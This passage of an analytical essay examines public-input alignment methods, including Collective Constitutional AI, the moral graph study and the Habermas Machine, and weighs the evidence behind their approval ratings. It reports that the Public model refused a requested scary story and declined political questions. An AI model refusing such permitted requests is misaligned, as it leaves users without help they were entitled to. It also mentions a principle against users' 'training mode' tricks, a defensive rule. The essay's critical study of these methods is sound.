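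Many statements were close to the cutoff, and the estimates were fairly rough. Each participant voted on only about a seventh of the 275 statements, so the average statement had at most 139 votes, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. An estimate of 85% from 50 votes has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

### After the vote

Merging and rewording the statements left 75 principles. Even a small edit can change the meaning of a statement people agreed to. One participant asked for balanced information reflecting "both sides of the political spectrum". In the merged principle, this became information that reflects "all sides of a situation". Someone could want a chatbot to be even-handed between Republicans and Democrats but not about whether the moon landings happened.

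The format of the instructions also turned prohibitions into comparisons. A statement that the AI shouldn't cause harm became an instruction to choose the response that is "least harmful". During training, a language model applies such instructions to pairs of responses, and if both are harmful, it still chooses the less harmful one.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The Public model used the new principles and the Standard model used Anthropic's.

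| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine |
| Match with the opinions of US political groups (OpinionQA) | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | Higher |
| Hired raters, helpfulness (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
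| Hired raters, "harmfulness" (Elo score) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The Public model's clearest advantage is its lower bias. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because the public had asked for an AI that is understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. They also show that public input did not noticeably weaken the model's abilities.

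The raters' results are harder to interpret because the table labels the last score "harmfulness" while the text discusses it as harmlessness. The Standard model scored slightly higher, so it did better on safety if the score measures harmlessness and worse if it measures harmfulness. Confusingly, the paper then concludes that people found the Standard model slightly more *helpful*. The score probably measures harmlessness, because raters chose the response they preferred and the scores count wins. The difference is small in either case. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, and Huang and colleagues call it only just statistically significant.

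On the opinion test, the model trained on the public's principles gave answers less like the public's opinions, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the Public model declined to answer political questions more often, probably due to the principles about being unbiased. People may well want a chatbot that keeps out of politics, in which case the lower score would reflect their wishes. But they might also have pictured a chatbot that sets out both sides, and we can't tell from the vote which they meant.

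None of these tests measured what the participants thought of the trained model. The hired raters compared the models on helpfulness and harmlessness, but not on how closely they followed the public's principles.

### Approving a principle and approving a reply

A few of the published replies suggest how much approval of a principle could differ from approval of the model's behavior. One principle in the Public constitution is to choose the response that is "least scary". When asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model declined and the Standard model told one. A person could sincerely agree that AI should not be scary and still be annoyed by that refusal.

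Another principle is to choose the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied "Absolutely!" and described itself as continuously learning. The Standard model replied, more accurately, that its knowledge was fixed by its training. The Public constitution also requires truthfulness in several places, but it doesn't rank its principles.

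Huang and colleagues also asked the Public model whether it agreed with its own principle about not giving information without high confidence. They count the reply as agreement. It begins by agreeing but then warns that withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence could limit transparency, which is nearly the opposite of the principle.

Two of the researchers wrote the prompts for these comparisons to bring out differences between the models, so the replies don't show how often such differences occur. Some differences favoured the Public model. For example, it stated plainly that the moon landings were real, while the Standard model said it had no view.

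In later work, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether models follow their principles. For *C3AI*, they trained a small open model on Anthropic's 58-principle constitution. For each principle, another copy of the small model compared pairs of replies to 300 prompts and chose the reply that fitted the principle better. The replies were not labelled to show which came from the trained model. A score of 50%, with the trained model's reply chosen half the time, would mean the training had made no difference.

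The trained model averaged 45.5%, so its replies fitted the principles slightly worse overall than those of the model it started from. It did best on avoiding aggression (62.7%) and caution about medical advice (62.0%), and worst on broad positive aims such as friendliness (25.7%), putting humanity first (24.7%) and ethical sensitivity (23.3%). Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that such models handle specific prohibitions better than abstract ideals.

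If this finding holds more widely, it is a problem for public constitutions, because over half of the Public constitution's principles encourage good qualities rather than forbid bad ones. But the study didn't test that constitution, and both the trained model and the judge were small. The training conversations also concerned harmlessness, so they provided little training in friendliness.

### Why vague statements do well

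Here, a vague statement is one that leaves open what it requires in particular cases. The Public constitution has several such principles. One is to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", another the one that is "most acceptable", and a third the one that is "most worthwhile". Probably no one would vote against the first, but two people who agree with it may disagree every time they use it to choose between responses.

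Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) use the "good qualities" principle in *Chain of Alignment* to show the problem with vague principles. Deciding which reply has the most good qualities is a value judgment, so whoever applies the principle sets the norm. In Constitutional AI, a language model applies it, so the public has approved the principle without settling much about which replies it favors.

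Klingefjord and colleagues similarly complain that the principles are open to many interpretations and that nothing determines which principle takes priority in a given context. Their list of comments that they say Collective Constitutional AI identified as shared values is less reliable, because it includes "The AI should not give advice", which Huang and colleagues list among the statements that failed because too few people agreed.

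Participants approved both the common good and individual autonomy as values, but did not agree on which should come first. Huang and colleagues included a seed statement that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither won enough agreement across the two groups to be included in the final constitution, which tells the AI both to encourage the common good and to respect human autonomy. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this left the trade-offs to the model.

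Some arithmetic shows why this is likely to happen. Suppose every separate commitment in a statement puts off 3% of people, and a different 3% each time, more or less at random. The share who accept a statement with *m* commitments is then

0.97^*m*

A statement with five commitments keeps the approval of 86% of people, and one with six keeps 83%. A statement can therefore contain at most five commitments when there are two opinion groups and it needs about 85% approval in each, but only two when there are five groups and it needs 94%. The measure that protects minorities from being outvoted thus also increases the pressure to write statements with fewer commitments.

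The scoring rule also favors vague statements. The score is based on the probability of an "agree" vote, so "Pass / Unsure" lowers it as much as "Disagree" does. People are more likely to be unsure about a detailed rule on, say, medical information than about whether an AI should be kind.

The pressure is even greater when everyone must accept the text. On the same assumption, a text with one commitment has an 86% chance of satisfying everyone in a group of five, but only about a 5% chance in a group of 100. The Habermas Machine doesn't require unanimity, and its statements for small groups were informative, but the same pressure could produce the "short, bland statements" that Tessler, Evans and colleagues fear in large groups.

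Writers can notice the incentive to be vague. In the Agora experiment, students drafted policies to win predicted support, and one told Ravi and colleagues that "the less you say, it seems better."

The arithmetic leaves out commitments that win people over. In the voting-age group, making the change conditional on better civic education gives opponents a reason to accept a statement they would otherwise reject. Dong and colleagues also found no significant link between ambiguity and cross-group support in the four consultations they studied. Some fairly specific principles did pass in Collective Constitutional AI, including two that disadvantage hardly anyone: the AI should not fall for tricks, such as a user claiming that it is in "training mode", and it should ask for clarification when a question is unclear.

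Specific statements probably reach consensus when agreeing with them requires nobody to give anything up, while only vague statements do so on contested questions. A researcher could check this against the published votes by having people rate how specific and how contested each of the 275 statements is, then comparing those ratings with the consensus scores.

### When general agreement is enough

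The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended vague agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He argued that societies with deep moral disagreements get by because people don't insist on settling everything. People can agree to protect an endangered species for different reasons, some religious and others economic. They can also agree on a principle, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about pornography or hate speech. Constitutions rely on such agreement. The US Constitution bans "cruel and unusual punishments" without listing them, and a list might never have won enough votes.

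On this view, a public constitution full of general principles works as constitutions normally do. Participants have ruled out some options and given guidance for choosing among the rest, and later decisions can supply the detail.

The defence works when people accept whoever makes those later decisions and can see and challenge the decisions themselves. Courts publish their reasons, lawyers argue about them, and legislatures can sometimes respond. In Constitutional AI, a language model supplies the detail by choosing between pairs of replies during training. Nobody publishes these choices, and participants have no way to appeal them. A developer could come closer to the legal system by publishing a record of how the trained model handles hard cases under each principle, and by holding further votes on disputed cases.

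Another defence of general principles is that they work. Kyrychenko and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kundu and colleagues, who found that training on a few general principles about the good of humanity produced relatively harmless assistants, while specific principles gave finer control. This is a reason to use general principles, but it does little to justify treating public approval of them as a measure of success. If a model behaves well when told only to do what is good for humanity, it must have learned most of what "good" means elsewhere, so the public's vote for that principle explains very little of the model's behaviour.

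Sunstein was mainly interested in people who agree about what to do in a particular case but disagree about the theory behind it. Collective Constitutional AI instead collected agreement on abstract principles and left open how they apply to particular cases. Sunstein's argument therefore supports asking the public about cases at least as strongly as it supports asking about principles.

### What the remedies cost

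A minimum length, the simplest remedy, would not exclude every vague statement. A minimum of eight words, for example, would rule out most slogans but would allow "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which has nine.

A more thorough remedy is to stop looking for one statement that suits everybody. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, divide a population into equal blocs and look for a statement that represents each bloc closely. How the system counts satisfaction turns out to matter a great deal. They give an example in which two people must choose two statements:

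| | Statement written for Ann | Statement written for Ben | Bland statement 1 | Bland statement 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's rating | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben's rating | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If the system adds up each person's ratings of both statements in a pair, the two bland statements win, because each person gives them 4 points and the specific pair only 3. If it counts only each person's rating of the statement assigned to them, the specific pair wins by 3 points to 2. Fish and colleagues chose the second method because the first would lead to sets of "vague, inoffensive statements" that reveal little about what people think.

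The researchers tried this on abortion policy. A language model drew five statements from the written opinions of 100 US residents, and another 100 people rated them. The researchers then assigned 20 raters to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

The same people gave much lower ratings to statements written for others. The average across these five statements and five more from a simpler method, a single request to GPT-4o, was 2.74 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 5.31 for the assigned statements. A system looking for one broadly approved text would probably have rejected most of them, although nearly everyone found one that fitted very well. The 84% is partly due to having five statements to choose from and to matching people with statements after they had given their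 ratings. The simpler method reached 78%.

The drawback is that the five statements aren't common ground. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one combined discomfort about abortion with support for legal exceptions. They describe a divided public well, but a legislature couldn't enact all five. A chatbot can describe all five positions to a user, but it still needs a single rule about whether to recommend one.

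*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) refines the method by giving the whole set of statements a word limit, which the system divides among groups in proportion to their size. The system looks first for statements that people would rate at the top of the scale, and accepts lower ratings only when it can't find enough support. It scored better than four alternatives on reviews of medicines and proposals for improving a city, but the scores came from a separate set of AI predictions, not from participants. The system also takes a fair amount of time and computation to run. Summarising comments from 80 or fewer people in about 160 words took between half an hour and an hour, and used at least 9.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input.

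Researchers can also measure specificity separately from support, as Ravi and colleagues did in Agora. Their rubric gives 0 for no clear stance, 1 for a general direction, 2 for one definite detail and 3 for several details that depend on one another. "The voting age is an important issue" would score 0, "The voting age should come down" 1, and "The voting age should be 16" 2. The last statement could score 3 if it made the change conditional on a set number of hours of civics teaching.

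A developer could report this score beside the approval rate, so that readers could tell whether 90% of participants had supported a platitude or a policy. Applying the rubric would take little human work, because a language model's scores agreed closely with those of two human coders on 12 test statements. But a more specific statement isn't necessarily better. "The voting age should be 43" also gets a 2, and a system that selected statements for specificity might add details nobody had asked for.

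Showing people what the model does is the most direct way to address the gap between principles and behaviour. Huang and colleagues suggest giving participants examples of model behaviour and asking them to judge particular cases. OpenAI moved in this direction in its 2025 collective alignment work, when it asked more than 1,000 people to rank alternative replies to sensitive prompts and compared their rankings with its written rules. Because these participants ranked replies instead of voting on principles, the rule that should cover the cases has to be inferred from their rankings.

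Asking people to judge cases also has drawbacks. A person can judge only a few dozen in a sitting, and a chatbot will face far more. Konya and colleagues raise the deeper problem that a judgment about a reply mixes what people want with what they expect to happen. Someone reading a reply to a user in a mental health crisis may prefer a warm, reassuring one because they think it will keep the user safe. If they are wrong, following their preference defeats their own aim.

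Konya and colleagues therefore split the work between the public and experts. About 300 members of the US public supplied views on how an AI should respond to mental health questions, and GPT-4 and seven experts turned these into objectives, such as outcomes to bring about or avoid. Another 300 or so people voted on the objectives. The experts then helped write specific rules they thought would achieve the objectives.

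Support for the final objectives ranged from 96% to 98%, compared with 76% for a mental health policy from an earlier exercise. Konya and colleagues suspect the difference arises because "agreeing on objectives is easier than agreeing on policies", which fits the worry about vague statements. The comparison is loose because the two exercises differed in other ways and the researchers kept only objectives with more than 75% support.

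Separating the vague part from the specific part lets them check how well the specific part serves the vague one. For each pairing of a rule with an objective, they took the share of experts who thought the rule would help and subtracted the share who thought it would hurt. The average was 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the rules were helpful on balance but far from certain to work. An AI grader using the rules also agreed closely with experts about which of 65 replies served the objectives (a correlation of 0.84). However, the public never judged the replies, so the 96% still measures only approval of the aims.

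Any of these projects could end by showing voters replies from the trained model. Those who agreed that an AI should not be scary could read the refusal to tell a scary story and say whether that was what they meant. If most would have preferred the story, the principle needs an exception for users who ask to be frightened, and participants could vote on that more specific rule.

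## What participants endorsed in the moral graph study

Klingefjord and colleagues considered the principles in a public constitution too vague to guide a model, so they designed their values cards to be more specific. A developer should therefore learn more from someone's approval of a card than from a vote for "the AI should be kind". How much more the developer learns depends on what people knew about the card and its intended use when they approved it.

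### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

The 500 participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation, and spent a median of 15 minutes on the study. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6.

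A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked participants what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. Some began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", so the researchers instructed the chatbot to ask what good thing lay behind the rule, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. The card was supposed to leave out anything that matters only as a means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, but the card would include only their wish for a place intimate enough to talk.

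About 97% of participants had a card by the end. The system merged a new card with an existing one when the two seemed to express the same value, which left 85 values in the final graph. So roughly 400 of the about 485 people with a card are represented in the graph by a card that the chatbot first wrote for somebody else.

Participants also looked at six cards and picked those they thought were wise to apply to their question. They voted on three of the AI-written stories about changing values, then took the survey.

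### The survey answers

Most of these figures come from the paper, but the 71% comes from *OpenAI x DFT*, an October 2023 report by the Meaning Alignment Institute, which ran the study.

| What the researchers asked about | Favourable answers |
|---|---|
| Whether the merged version of their card represented them well | 95% |
| Whether they felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Whether their own value had a fair position in the graph | 89% |
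| Whether they gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| Whether the process clarified their thinking | 71% |
| Whether they learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

Klingefjord and colleagues quote one question in full in their text: "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" The 89.1% probably comes from this question or one close to it. The question asks about two things at once, and someone could recognise herself in her card but doubt her votes. It doesn't ask about anything other people submitted.

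The researchers also found no correlation between people's answers to this question and how ideological a language model rated their opening message. They had thought that strongly ideological participants might feel the chatbot was trying to convert them, and the result suggests that most didn't. But nearly everyone answered 4 or 5 out of 5, and with so little variation, a correlation would be hard to detect.

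The 89% figure has been described in four different ways. Klingefjord and colleagues report it in their results as the share of participants who agreed that their own value had ended up in a fair position, after seeing it beside one value that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. Their abstract says that 89% thought "the final moral graph was fair". An appendix says that people with a less wise value endorsed the winning value ahead of their own in 89% of cases, and refers the reader back to the results on fair positions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team and many others, gives 89% as the share who agreed that both the process and the output were fair.

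Only the version in the results matches the question participants were asked. No participant could judge the whole graph, because each saw at most 15 of the 85 cards (their own, the six to choose from, two in each story and the two neighbours) and considered about five of the 100 links.

The appendix makes the strongest claim. If the voting-age group held a vote and the member who wants to keep the age at 18 lost by three to two, she might agree that the count was fair. That wouldn't mean she endorsed a voting age of 16 over her own view.

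According to the abstract, people also thought the graph was fair "even if their value wasn't voted as the wisest", but the 89% covers all participants, including those whose values won. If a quarter of them held winning values and all said yes, the rate among everyone else would still be about 85%. So most people whose values lost probably accepted where their own value ended up, which is a respectable result even without the larger claims.

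The description of the respect result changed in a similar way. The survey asked whether people had gained respect for other participants, but the Meaning Alignment Institute summarises the result as respect "for those across the political divide".

OpenAI makes a narrower claim for CoVal, its collection of scoring rubrics based on public input. It says the rubrics reflect the views of the people surveyed, and warns that different prompts, populations or ways of combining the answers would produce different rubrics.

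### Two runs on Polis

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two deliberations on Polis, the voting platform used in Collective Constitutional AI, with 300 people in each. One repeated that project's exercise, with 25 of its seed statements and the same invitation to pick rules for a chatbot. The other was about how ChatGPT should answer the girl considering an abortion, and its seed statements were 25 opening replies from the moral graph interviews.

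The moral graph process scored higher than Polis voting on every question the researchers considered relevant. With samples of this size, a difference of more than about five percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, so the comparison is good evidence that people preferred the moral graph process.

The high ratings show that participants approved of the moral graph process, but they are much weaker evidence about why. Participants talked about their own lives with a chatbot that, in the one transcript in the paper, thanked its interviewee in six of its ten replies. They then received a written description of what they cared about. Polis participants voted on strangers' sentences. The abortion run keeps the topic the same, but it started from people's first replies, which the interview is meant to get past. The interview and the description are part of the moral graph process, so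 it is fair to count them when comparing the two processes as wholes. But people could give the same high ratings after an interview and a description, without a graph.

Running that shorter version with another 300 people would show how much the graph adds. The question about fair positions needs a separate comparison because it refers to a graph that Polis doesn't produce. Researchers could show Polis participants how their statement ranked beside two others and ask whether the ranking was fair.

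### Becoming wiser in a story

The links in the graph come from stories that GPT-4 writes. The model groups values that might be wiser or less wise versions of each other, works out what both are "really about", and writes a first-person account of someone moving from one to the other. Participants then confirm or reject the direction the model chose.

In the published example, the narrator used to believe in discipline, stuck to routines and felt "exhausted and uninspired". Then, after chatting with a friend about astronomy, the narrator happily spent hours on research. The narrator says "there was no need for discipline or force" and concludes that sparking curiosity is the better way to grow.

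Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another, in a given context, if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The narrator of the story says this has happened. A reader who votes yes may only be believing the narrator, and the story seems to give no reason for doubt because nothing in it goes wrong. The story is also about an adult's hobby, astronomy, while the parent asked about a child who won't do his homework. The example doesn't help much when the homework is on a subject the child finds dull.

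The researchers wrote their instructions so that the stories would imply a gain in wisdom, because they wanted people to judge a particular kind of change and not just pick a favourite value. They compare this to deliberative democracy, where people vote after hearing reasons. The aim is sensible, but organisers of deliberative events normally brief participants on both sides, while each story here supports only one. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the result and that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people.

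Participants mostly agreed about which values were wiser. In its 2023 report, the institute counted 71 possible links with enough votes to consider, and dropped only two because participants disagreed. The institute takes this as a sign that people agree about values more than they seem to, but one-sided stories could produce the same agreement.

To find out, the researchers could have had GPT-4 write an equally persuasive story in which the change runs the other way. Its narrator might follow every passing enthusiasm, finish nothing, and learn from a demanding teacher that discipline makes curiosity worthwhile. If most readers also said that this narrator became wiser, the votes would reflect GPT-4's storytelling. If they still preferred curiosity, we could have some confidence in the link. The institute writes that, for the method to work with superintelligent AI, moral reasoning has to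 be "hard to counterfeit", meaning that an AI can't produce a good-sounding story for any change it chooses. Reversed stories would be an easy first test of that condition.

There were also few votes per link. Three votes from each of 500 people make 1,500, or at most 15 per link on average. The researchers then rank the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. A value scores higher when people judge it wiser than other values, especially if those values also score highly. One persuasive story can therefore affect the ranking of values several links away.

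PageRank is also one of the method's main attractions. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 interviews about abortion in which people mentioned having had or considered one. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of these interviews, or about 13. It rose towards the top of the ranking as the researchers added links from more participants, but slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes. They see this as a way for expertise to rise in the ranking without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are. An ordinary vote can't easily do that. But this is one value in one scenario, and GPT-4 may simply be good at writing stories that end in informed autonomy.

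### Cards from other questions

Each participant chose from six cards, some of which people had written in response to a different question. If cards applied only to the question they were written for, participants should have picked those written for their own question more often. They picked these 38.2% of the time and the others 38.3%. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations.

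A less flattering explanation is that people would agree with the cards in any context. Few people would object to helping a user "think critically" or find a mentor, whether the conversation is about abortion or homework.

The card selection method makes it hard to choose between these explanations. The system took the 12 most popular cards and the 12 newest, ranked them by similarity to the participant's own card, and showed the top six. A parent whose card was about igniting curiosity would rarely see a card about religious duty, but might well see one from the abortion question about helping people think for themselves. The system therefore removed many of the cards that wouldn't have carried over to another question before participants chose, so nearly equal rates are unsurprising under either explanation.

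Overall, participants picked about 38% of the six cards they saw, or roughly 2.3 each, even though the system favoured popular cards that resembled their own. This counts against the idea that people will approve of any card, but it isn't decisive, because some may have chosen two or three and moved on.

The averages could also hide cards that do very well on one question and badly on another. A better test would show people cards at random and compare each card's results across the three questions. It should include a few bland decoy cards that the model wrote without interviewing anybody. If the decoys did as well as the real cards, the cards' popularity would show little about anyone's values.

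Generality also seems to conflict with the reason for making the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues object to ordinary voting partly because values are "highly contextual", yet they welcome evidence that people are just as happy to use a card elsewhere. They answer that a context is a feature such as "when advising someone in distress", which can occur in a conversation about abortion or about parenting, rather than the question itself. This is reasonable, but it means that where a card applies depends on how a language model words these contexts.

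### "Only with fellow Christians"

The full "Religious Adherence" interview, in the paper's appendix, shows how much can depend on where a card applies. The participant's opening answer was that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. This answer received the highest rating for ideology.

The chatbot asked for a personal story, and when the participant answered with a commandment, it asked again. The participant then described a time in college when they thought they were pregnant. They wrote that they would have had an abortion because they were "more concerned about myself". Looking back, they remembered how scared they had been, and they now tried to consider how others would feel. They also said the Bible gives guidance for almost any circumstance. The chatbot asked whether consulting it made them feel more confident and more aligned with their values,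 and they said it did.

The resulting card has four lines, covering situations where religious beliefs guide the user's decisions, feelings of "loyalty and blessing", actions that fit those beliefs, and the consequences of not following them. The participant hadn't mentioned loyalty or blessing. They had mentioned fear and concern for others, and neither is on the card.

The participant would accept the card only for Christian users. The chatbot first replied that ChatGPT would respect people of other faiths according to their own values. The participant objected to exactly that and said no. The chatbot then explained that the purpose was to learn how their values might guide ChatGPT's interactions "with you specifically". The participant then said "yes", still only for fellow Christians, and the chatbot submitted the card.

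This description doesn't fit the project, because the institute's stated goal is "one fine-tuned model" for Republicans, Democrats and eventually people around the world. The graph is meant to supply the winning values for each context, whoever the user is. The participant conditionally agreed to a card for their own conversations, but the researchers added it to a target shared by all users.

The condition holds in the scenario itself, because the girl asking about an abortion is a Christian. It may not hold in other situations, where Klingefjord and colleagues hope the value will also be used. A context such as "when advising someone in distress" doesn't mention religion, and the card doesn't record the condition.

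This is one conversation, and probably an unusually difficult one. The institute released data on participants' contributions, so a researcher could look for other conditional approvals and check how the chatbot described the cards' purpose. A simple fix would be for the chatbot to explain that the card might guide answers to anyone, and then record on the card any condition the participant sets.

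Klingefjord and colleagues present the same conversation as a success, and they have a point. It began with an accusation of murder and ended with something a developer could use to help a religious user. In the graph, other participants judged the value "Faith-anchored personal growth" to be wiser. Under this value, ChatGPT would consider a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience. Many people on both sides of the abortion debate could probably accept that as advice for the girl, and a poll on abortion would not have revealed it. A person could also trace the value back to the interviews behind it, which isn't possible with an ordinary reward model trained on thousands of comparisons.

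It is less clear whether this participant would accept it, because applied to a Muslim user, "Faith-anchored personal growth" would encourage the relationship with a faith that the participant called false. The chatbot made the disagreement easier to live with by shifting the focus from what God requires to what a person pays attention to, but the participant's concern was what God requires.

### Recognising a value as one's own

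It is reasonable to measure whether participants feel represented, because they know things about their values that no one else does. But people can recognise themselves in text that has little to do with them. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a 1949 study by the psychologist Forer, in which people rated generic personality descriptions as highly accurate when told the descriptions had been written specifically for them. A participant who receives a card after ten minutes of personal questions also has good reason to think it was written for them.

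The 95% approval of merged cards could mean that many people share these values, as Klingefjord and colleagues intend, or that the cards are broad enough to suit almost anyone. Giving some participants a stranger's card at random would help distinguish between these explanations.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) included a control of roughly this kind. Twenty people chatted with an AI companion for about a month. Language models then answered questions about wealth, community and personal matters on their behalf, and the participants rated from 0 to 100% how much each answer sounded like them, without knowing what it was based on. The average rating was 77% for answers based on their chats, 73% for answers based on a values survey they had filled in, 51% for answers based on random values, and 35% for answers written to be the participants' opposite.

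Participants therefore gave generic text some credit, and a few gave the random answers middling scores because the answers were "nice" or general. But they scored generic text clearly lower than text based on the person. If values cards work similarly, people's tendency to accept flattering generalities could inflate the 95% without explaining all of it.

The same study suggests that a profile can feel right and still be wrong in detail. Participants gave an AI-made map of their conversations an average of 3.95 out of 5 for accurately representing their values. When they later compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 chose the one from their own survey answers over the one the AI had inferred. These results don't conflict, since the map and the charts were different things, but the map's good rating would have been a poor guide to how participants judged the AI's chart.

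The AI also predicted people's answers to the 57 survey questions, doing better than chance but still making many errors. On a six-point scale, it matched 30.1% of answers exactly and came within one point on 63.6%. Random guessing would match about 17% exactly and come within one point a third to a half of the time.

One participant rated the importance of national security 5 out of 6, while the AI gave it 2 because the topic had never come up. After reading this explanation, he decided the AI was right, saying, "I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues interpret this as a fluent explanation persuading someone to doubt his own view. He may also have learned something about himself, and his agreement would look the same either way. They treat people's judgments only as evidence of perceived alignment. Their sample was small, young and recruited through personal contacts.

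Edelman and colleagues recognise this problem in other methods. They write that when people express values to an AI as free text, satisfaction may reflect successful elicitation "or subtle manipulation, with no clear way to tell the difference". They argue that structured values, such as those on the cards, are harder to distort. The structure does rule out slogans, but GPT-4 still proposes the wording and the participant accepts it, so the same doubt applies to the cards.

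Researchers can test inferred values without relying on approval by checking whether the values predict what people choose later. *Beyond Value Elicitation*, a 2025 study, does this for privacy. Participants played a role-playing game, and a language model inferred their values from it. A few days later, they answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code for a discount, and the researchers compared their answers with the model's predictions.

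A similar test would work for values cards. A week after the interview, participants could read pairs of unlabelled ChatGPT replies to a new question, one based on their own card and the other on a neighbouring card. If they chose the reply based on their own card only half the time, the card would have captured little that matters to them in practice, even if it had seemed to fit well.

The institute planned to generate replies from the cards and ask people whether the replies reflected their values as they had meant them. Klingefjord's grant proposal, *Wise AI*, set out a plan to fine-tune an open model. In 2025 Edelman and colleagues still listed as an open question whether values elicited this way can reliably guide an AI in ways that users would endorse. In its first report, the institute had warned that participants were judging only the process, and that satisfaction would probably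 fall once a moral graph had consequences that some of them disliked.

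## Whether opinion change supports the approval ratings

A participant can rate a statement highly without changing her view of the issue. If her view does change, that looks like separate evidence, because the change concerns the issue itself, such as the voting age, rather than a text about it. Tessler and colleagues offer such changes as a second sign that their system, the Habermas Machine, works. They trained it only to win endorsement, so a fall in disagreement is at least not a result they optimised it to produce.

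Participants rated their position on each question just before and just after the whole session, on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Tessler and colleagues summarised each group's answers with a group agreement index, the gap between the two sides in percentage points:

group agreement = | % who agree − % who disagree |

If 80% of a group agree that taxes are too high and 20% disagree, the index is 60. An even split gives 0 and unanimity gives 100. The voting-age group, with three supporters and two opponents, starts at 20.

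### An eight-point rise

In three sets of experiments with 1,692 participants, the index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points, an average of about eight. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

When one member of a five-person group switches from the minority to the majority, the index rises by 40 points. An average rise of eight points therefore amounts to one switch in every five groups, or a net one person in 25. The increase in unanimity may largely reflect the same switches. If every newly unanimous group had started with a single dissenter, those groups would account for 6.3 of the 8.6 points.

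The index measures only which side participants take, not how strongly they feel. A lone dissenter who moves from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" raises it by 40 points, but a move of the same size from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" leaves it unchanged.

People also change their answers for no particular reason. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, asked 1,173 Americans for their position on a policy, then had about a third of them watch an unrelated seven-minute video. Afterwards, 17.4% of the video watchers gave a different answer on a seven-point scale, and 6.4% had switched between being for, against and neutral. Random switches like these should mostly cancel out, so they don't explain the eight points, but a net movement of one person in 25 is small by comparison.

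### Reading opinions and talking about them

Members learn what the others think from a group statement, and that alone might bring their views closer. To test this, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who read and rated one another's opinions but never saw a group statement. Their agreement index barely changed (an estimated fall of half a point, with a standard error of one point), and the difference from the Habermas Machine groups was statistically significant. The people in this comparison also answered the same questions twice, so being asked again doesn't explain the rise in the Habermas Machine groups either.

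The Habermas Machine result shows that a joint statement moves people more than a set of separate opinions does, but it doesn't show that AI mediation moves them more than a conversation would. The one-page summary of the article describes the 372 participants as having "directly exchanged views, unmediated", but each contributed a paragraph and nobody replied to anyone. Li and colleagues' video watchers went on to discuss the policy by text chat in groups of three, without an AI mediator, and the distance between the most extreme members of each group shrank by an average of 0.37 points on the seven-point scale.

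The 372 also had no critique round, so writing critiques may have changed people's minds. The experiment with human mediators makes that less likely. It had no critique round either, but in an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds that the human mediator's statement won. They suggest that convergence may come from this kind of mediation in general rather than from anything distinctive about the AI.

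If they are right, we don't need the model's biases or its smooth prose to explain why views converged. But members compared the two statements in every round, so the AI's statement could have influenced even those who preferred the human's. An experiment in which some groups saw only a human mediator's statement would show whether it did.

### Who moved, and towards whom

Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds, had not changed in 60.3%, and had moved in some other way in 4.6%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least 27% of rounds, a participant preferred the group statement without reporting any change of view, perhaps because it was fuller or better written than what they had managed in five minutes.

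About 77% of rounds began with some disagreement. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, depending on the set of experiments, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. Tessler and colleagues reasonably conclude that the statements did not simply favour the majority. Still, the shift towards the majority was stronger than these figures suggest, because the minority would grow more often if members switched sides at random. In a group split three to two, three people can leave the majority and only two can leave the minority. The majority gained even though the revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight.

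The more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their later positions reflected the other members' initial positions. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that finding a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift.

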